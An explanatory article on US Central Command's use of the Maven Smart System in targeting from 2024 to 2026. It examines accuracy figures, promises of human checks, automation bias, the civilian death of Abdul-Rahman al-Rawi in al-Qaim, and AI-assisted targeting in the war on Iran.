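Analysts can identify a point of interest without AI. In the example Moore gave at CSIS, a lorry attracted attention because it was shooting into the Red Sea. A warship's radar might track the missile and give analysts a rough launch area without computer vision. The algorithm would be more useful for finding the lorry before it fired or after it had moved.

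Target development begins when the analyst examines the image. The frame on the lorry could belong to a crane or a drilling rig, so the staff look for other evidence, such as earlier photographs or intercepted radio traffic. They also need to know who is using the lorry and whether anyone lives in the farmhouse. Moore told Bloomberg News that CENTCOM used Maven to help find potential targets but not to verify them, so people would make these judgements. They would not necessarily start afresh, though, because Maven may already have drawn a box around the lorry.

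If the lorry appears to be a valid target, the staff nominate it and send the evidence to reviewers, who may be in several countries. According to Foster's slides, staff used to track spreadsheet versions by hand, work from PowerPoint slides that did not update, and phone or email to find out what had changed. A reviewer could easily be looking at outdated coordinates. On the new platform, everyone sees the same entry and the software records each change, which should prevent some mistakes and save time.

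According to Foster, the new tools cut the time needed to nominate, submit and approve a "dynamic" target from days to hours. A dynamic target is one that is moving or that nobody had selected in advance, which would include the lorry. The lorry could be far away before a process lasting days finished. Even the four-hour data transfer that software later reduced to a click might have given the crew enough time to leave. Staff kept the old process in use at first in case the software failed.

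Foster attributed the faster approvals to automated workflows and shared data, and listed AI on a separate slide. Faster approvals matter as well as AI, because an algorithm that finds a launcher in seconds is of little use if approval takes two days.

Once a commander has approved the strike, someone has to choose an aircraft and a weapon. Moore said that Maven did not deploy weapons, and CENTCOM's recommendation engines had done poorly at choosing them. According to CSIS, however, by 2026 the Maven Smart System could propose and rank the aircraft or other forces available for a strike, and the user could order the strike from the same screen. Moore's account of which steps used AI therefore describes the system in early 2024, not as it is now.

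### How accurate was Maven?

Moore did not give Bloomberg an error rate. The best-known figures come from Bloomberg's other reporting on Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Neither figure is specific to the February strikes.

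A tool less accurate than its users can still be worth having if they do not have time to look at everything. Suppose that 100 launchers are spread evenly across a large set of images, and that the two percentages, 60 for Maven and 84 for an analyst, are the shares of launchers each would recognise. An analyst working alone, with time for only a tenth of the images, would see ten launchers and recognise about eight. Maven could search the whole set and mark 60 launchers. If the analyst then checked only the objects Maven had marked, and recognised 84 per cent of the real launchers among them, the analyst would identify about 50.

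Fifty is far better than eight, but another 50 launchers would go unfound, 40 because Maven missed them and ten because the analyst wrongly dismissed them. The calculation also ignores false detections. If Maven marked 500 cranes and lorries along with the 60 launchers, the analyst might not have time to check them all, and might approve some of the cranes and lorries by mistake. CENTCOM has not published the number of detections its analysts rejected in February 2024, which would give some idea of how serious this problem was.

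Airwars gives a lower figure, saying without a source that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change the landscape. This would be alarming if true, since some of the strikes of 2 February hit western Iraq. However, the DeepLearning.AI summary says that Maven did worse outside deserts. The figure probably also comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, and it more likely refers to snow, which Airwars lists with dense foliage and decoys as known problems in the sentence before the figure. Manson, who covers military AI for Bloomberg, told Bateman that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks when the Americans began using them to help Ukraine in 2022.

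The "below 30 per cent" figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of how Maven performed in Iraq. The 60 per cent figure is also an uncertain guide. In Ukraine, the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, so the accuracy of one version is weak evidence of how accurate the next will be. Conditions varied within CENTCOM's region too. Much of Houthi-held Yemen is mountainous, and a model that does well on open desert may do worse there.

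### Did Moore contradict herself?

Moore said in her November 2023 webinar that officials would usually put AI aside in a conflict. She does not appear to have explained publicly how this fits with her command already using AI in operations at the time, though the two may be compatible.

Finding objects may have met the conditions Moore had set for using AI, while choosing weapons may not have. This would be consistent with her Bloomberg interview, in which she praised computer vision and said that recommendation engines had fallen short, and with how selective staff had been about their tools after 7 October.

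The timing may also explain some of the difference. When Moore later spoke of more opportunities to target in the previous 60 to 90 days, the longer period reached back to about 28 November, the day of the webinar. The webinar took place before the Houthi campaign, which began with the first coalition strikes on 11 January, and before the attack on Tower 22. She may have expected her colleagues to be more cautious than they were, or she may have known in November how much they were using Maven but not yet been free to say so.

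## The dispute over human checks, 2024 to 2026

Moore's main assurance about AI in targeting was that people checked its output. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she told Bloomberg News in February 2024. She said US operators took the risk of AI mistakes seriously and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

This goes further than the usual official promise, which covers only the final decision. Schuyler Moore had made that narrower promise herself in a joint Fox News interview with Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI whom CENTCOM had just hired as its first AI adviser. She said a human "must and will always" make the final decision. But a person who checks only at the end sees only what the software has kept. A check after each step lets staff remove an error before anyone builds on it. If three reviewers in turn each miss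 one error in ten, and their lapses are independent, one error in a thousand gets past all three. The figure is nearer one in ten if the second and third assume that the first looked properly.

Moore's rule was also stricter than Pentagon policy. Manson told Hendrix that the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which could mean supervision and doesn't require a human in the loop. Andrew Moore told Fox News he had never heard anyone in the US military suggest autonomous weapons would be a good idea. Manson told Bateman about her later reporting that the Pentagon was trying to build some, including armed jet skis.

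In September 2024 Moore told the CSIS audience that AI gives a "first triage", not an answer, and that users "must – must, not should, must – check the outputs every step of the way". She worried that they would otherwise build "muscle memory" and conclude that the system ran without them. Critics of military AI make much the same point. Moore thought commands could reduce the risk by telling users plainly what the software could and could not do.

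### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old construction student in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, during the strikes that Moore later discussed with Bloomberg, he heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home. Within seconds a US missile hit a car beside him and killed him, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), from a joint investigation with the monitoring group Airwars. His brother Anmar said the family took two days to gather his remains.

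An Airwars record of the al-Qaim strikes lists up to three civilians reported killed and up to 15 wounded. Local people told Reuters that armed groups had stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one listed him among a militia brigade's dead, so Airwars counted him only in its upper estimate.

The United States admitted al-Rawi's death in stages. On 31 December 2024 the US-led coalition against Islamic State reported that two civilians had "more likely than not" died in a US strike. It did not say whether they died in al-Qaim or in al-Mayadeen, a Syrian town that US aircraft hit the same night. A companion record from Airwars lists only one civilian casualty in al-Mayadeen, a woman with light injuries, so both more likely died in al-Qaim. On 29 January 2025 the Pentagon sent al-Rawi's elder brother a letter of condolence, signed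 by an Air Force general, that did not mention how al-Rawi had died. In July 2025 a Pentagon report confirmed the death of one man and said officials had contacted his family. The family says it has received no compensation.

When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm.

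The first two answers are compatible only if the investigation could not have detected AI's involvement, which is quite possible. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says those assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. An investigation of that kind would find no indication of AI whether or not analysts had used it.

AI's role in al-Rawi's death is not established. The Independent suggests that he is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike, but the only evidence is Moore's general remark about that night's operation. Al-Rawi was also a bystander, so an algorithm could have classified the car correctly and the missile would still have killed him.

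An unnamed US official told the news site Arabi21 that aircraft had also hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began. This makes AI's involvement a little more plausible. If the car was one of these targets, staff had much less time to study it than they had for the weapons depots, and software that finds objects quickly would have been more useful. However, the official's examples were a missile site and drone launch sites, and did not include cars.

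### What a usable record would contain

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that "no way of knowing" implied that CENTCOM was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. Tracing that intelligence matters for preventing further deaths as well as for assigning blame. Developers should retrain the algorithm if a false detection led analysts to the car, but retraining would not help if the detection was right and the estimate of who was nearby was wrong.

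Dorsey may be reading too much into a press statement. The spokesperson may not have had access to the classified files, or may not have known which strikes Moore meant. Foster's slides from the same month show that CENTCOM's new software recorded each change to a target's entry. Manson told Hendrix that people have also argued to her that such systems could improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data. But an edit history might show that an analyst approved a target without showing what first drew the analyst to it, and tags help little if investigators don't consult them.

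A usable record would include the original image, the time, the version of the algorithm, and the label and confidence score it produced. It would name the people who examined the detection and show how long they took and what other evidence they used. It would also link these details to the estimate of civilian harm, the approval and the weapon that an aircraft released, so that an investigator could work backwards from a damaged street.

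The command would also need to keep the detections that analysts reject. If analysts reject 300 of every 1,000, the command can learn something about both the algorithm and the analysts. A rejection rate of zero would mean either that the algorithm is superb or that nobody is really checking its detections.

According to Airwars, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that by 2025 the agency was using AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a notice on the al-Qaim file would have answered the journalists' question about AI, but it would not have shown whether anyone had checked the output properly.

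### What a person can catch

Moore's rule covers whether a person checked, but not whether that person could have caught the error or whether anyone can reconstruct the check afterwards. In al-Rawi's case, CENTCOM says analysts did vet the target. They could hardly have seen him in earlier images, because he was indoors until seconds before the missile hit. CENTCOM has in effect said that it cannot reconstruct AI's part in the process.

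Some errors can't be seen in the software's output. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. It is not known whether AI contributed, but an analyst who checked the target against the same old intelligence would have found no discrepancy. Moore's phrase "pretty obvious" is reasonable for a crane that an algorithm has labelled as a rocket launcher, but much less so for a building whose use has changed.

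People also miss visible errors. Dorsey warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at the London School of Economics, told The Independent that human judgement "somewhat falls behind" when these systems work quickly and on a large scale.

Radiologists do a comparable job when they check software's reading of a scan. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category of cancer risk. The researchers chose a category to suggest for every image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when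 the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 per cent to about 46.

All these readings would have satisfied Moore's rule, since a trained person looked at every image. Yet even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages don't transfer to Maven, because a mammogram is harder to judge than a picture of a lorry and a doctor in an experiment has less at stake than an officer approving a strike, but experience probably helps there too. That gives more reason for Dorsey's further worry that armed forces are "de-skilling" themselves, since analysts who leave most identification to software get less practice at it.

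Manson described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to accept it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target, according to GZERO Media (2026). This anecdote alone doesn't prove automation bias, because accepting the detections was correct if they were right. Testing for bias would require knowing how often he accepted wrong ones.

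Alex Miller, the Army technologist who spoke alongside Moore at CSIS, had the opposite concern. He thought a user who got one really bad answer would never trust the system again. Both observations make sense if trust follows recent experience. In that case, a checker is most likely to stop looking after a long run of correct detections.

Haste, like misplaced trust, can weaken human checks. Press investigations of Israel's campaign in Gaza described people checking AI-generated targets in less than a minute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes this to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and analyst fatigue. Israel used different software from CENTCOM under its own rules, but pressure and fatigue could affect CENTCOM's staff in any busy war.

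### Where the saved time goes

Supporters argue that these tools can improve human checks, because staff who spend less time collecting information have more time to think about it. Cukor said that before such software, his people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest gathering data. Mande and Allen, who quote him in CSIS's explainer on the Maven Smart System, conclude that the system can speed up targeting decisions without reducing rigour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in May 2026 that humans and machines both make mistakes on their own, but that a good team of the two could "drastically reduce the errors".

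One of Maven's developers went further, writing that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Maven was not used in the strike. Nobody can test what would have happened, but software that spots people in a video could plausibly prevent some deaths of this kind.

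Cukor's figures show that the argument depends on how many targets the commander wants. In the example, a target needs 100 minutes of work, 97 to gather data and three to analyse it, and software then cuts the gathering to seven minutes. Staff who handle the same number of targets can now spend 93 minutes analysing each one. But if their commander wants ten times as many targets from the same staff, each gets ten minutes, with seven for gathering and three for analysis, as before. If the commander wants 50 times as many, each target gets two minutes in all, so analysis would get less than the original three minutes even if software gathered the data instantly.

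So better software gives staff the option of checking more carefully, and commanders decide whether staff use that option. The numbers in the example are close to those claimed for Maven. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had brought a tenfold increase and language models a further fivefold one.

### CENTCOM after Moore

Moore announced in November 2024 that she would leave to become an intelligence officer with US Naval Forces Europe-Africa and the Sixth Fleet, according to MeriTalk (2025). The 2026 articles about al-Rawi quote her earlier Bloomberg interviews but include no new comment from her. DefenseScoop's *Central Command gets new chief technology officer* (2025) reports that her successor, Joy Shanaberger, had advised Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under President Biden, and said she wanted to scale up CENTCOM's innovation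 work.

Moore's successors have used AI in a far larger war than any she discussed. Within a week of the first strikes on Iran, CENTCOM confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools and had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Pentagon put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. During the campaign, staff use of the Maven Smart System's language models reached about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in one day.

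Manson reported that the system could process 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterward. Reports that AI has raised the number of targets a day should be read with care, because these figures describe capacity rather than strikes. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, and its first day reached only a fifth of the supposed capacity. Israel averaged around 478 a day over the first 23 days of its bombing of Gaza, by Airwars' calculation.

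AI may not explain the first day's 1,000 targets either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads CENTCOM, called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. His comparison suggests that planners with months to prepare could assemble hundreds of targets for a single day long before Maven existed. AI probably made more difference later, against launchers that had moved.

The evidence that AI now ranks targets is fairly good. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Washington Post reporting that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and "prioritized those targets according to importance". Senior US officials said the system had helped identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A Pentagon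 spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it can also draft possible courses of action. None of these accounts describes AI putting together complete strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack.

CENTCOM's public position on human decisions has changed less. Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," in a March 2026 video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He added that AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). A spokesperson told Manson that the tools help generate "points of interest", the term Moore had used at CSIS.

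Cooper's promise covers only final decisions, like the narrower one Moore gave Fox News, so it doesn't establish that a person still checks every AI step. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives some reason for doubt. The developers of the Smart System described to her a decision cycle with humans at six points. With the software, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. This could still fit Moore's rule, but only if someone reviewed the output of each automated step before it fed into another. Manson did not say how the steps were arranged.

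Moore's November 2023 forecast that officials would usually put AI aside in a conflict has clearly not held in the Iran war, a major one. She also reported that recommendation engines did worse than people in that year's trials at proposing the order of attacks and choosing weapons, but the military now uses AI to help with both in that war. This shows greater confidence in the software, but CENTCOM has not published a new comparison with human planners, so it is unclear whether the software's advice is now as good as theirs.

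Moore complained in April 2023 that the command lacked the computing power to run its best models. That complaint still applies, but now because demand has grown so quickly. Stanley said in May 2026 that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the Pentagon could supply enough computing power to keep up.
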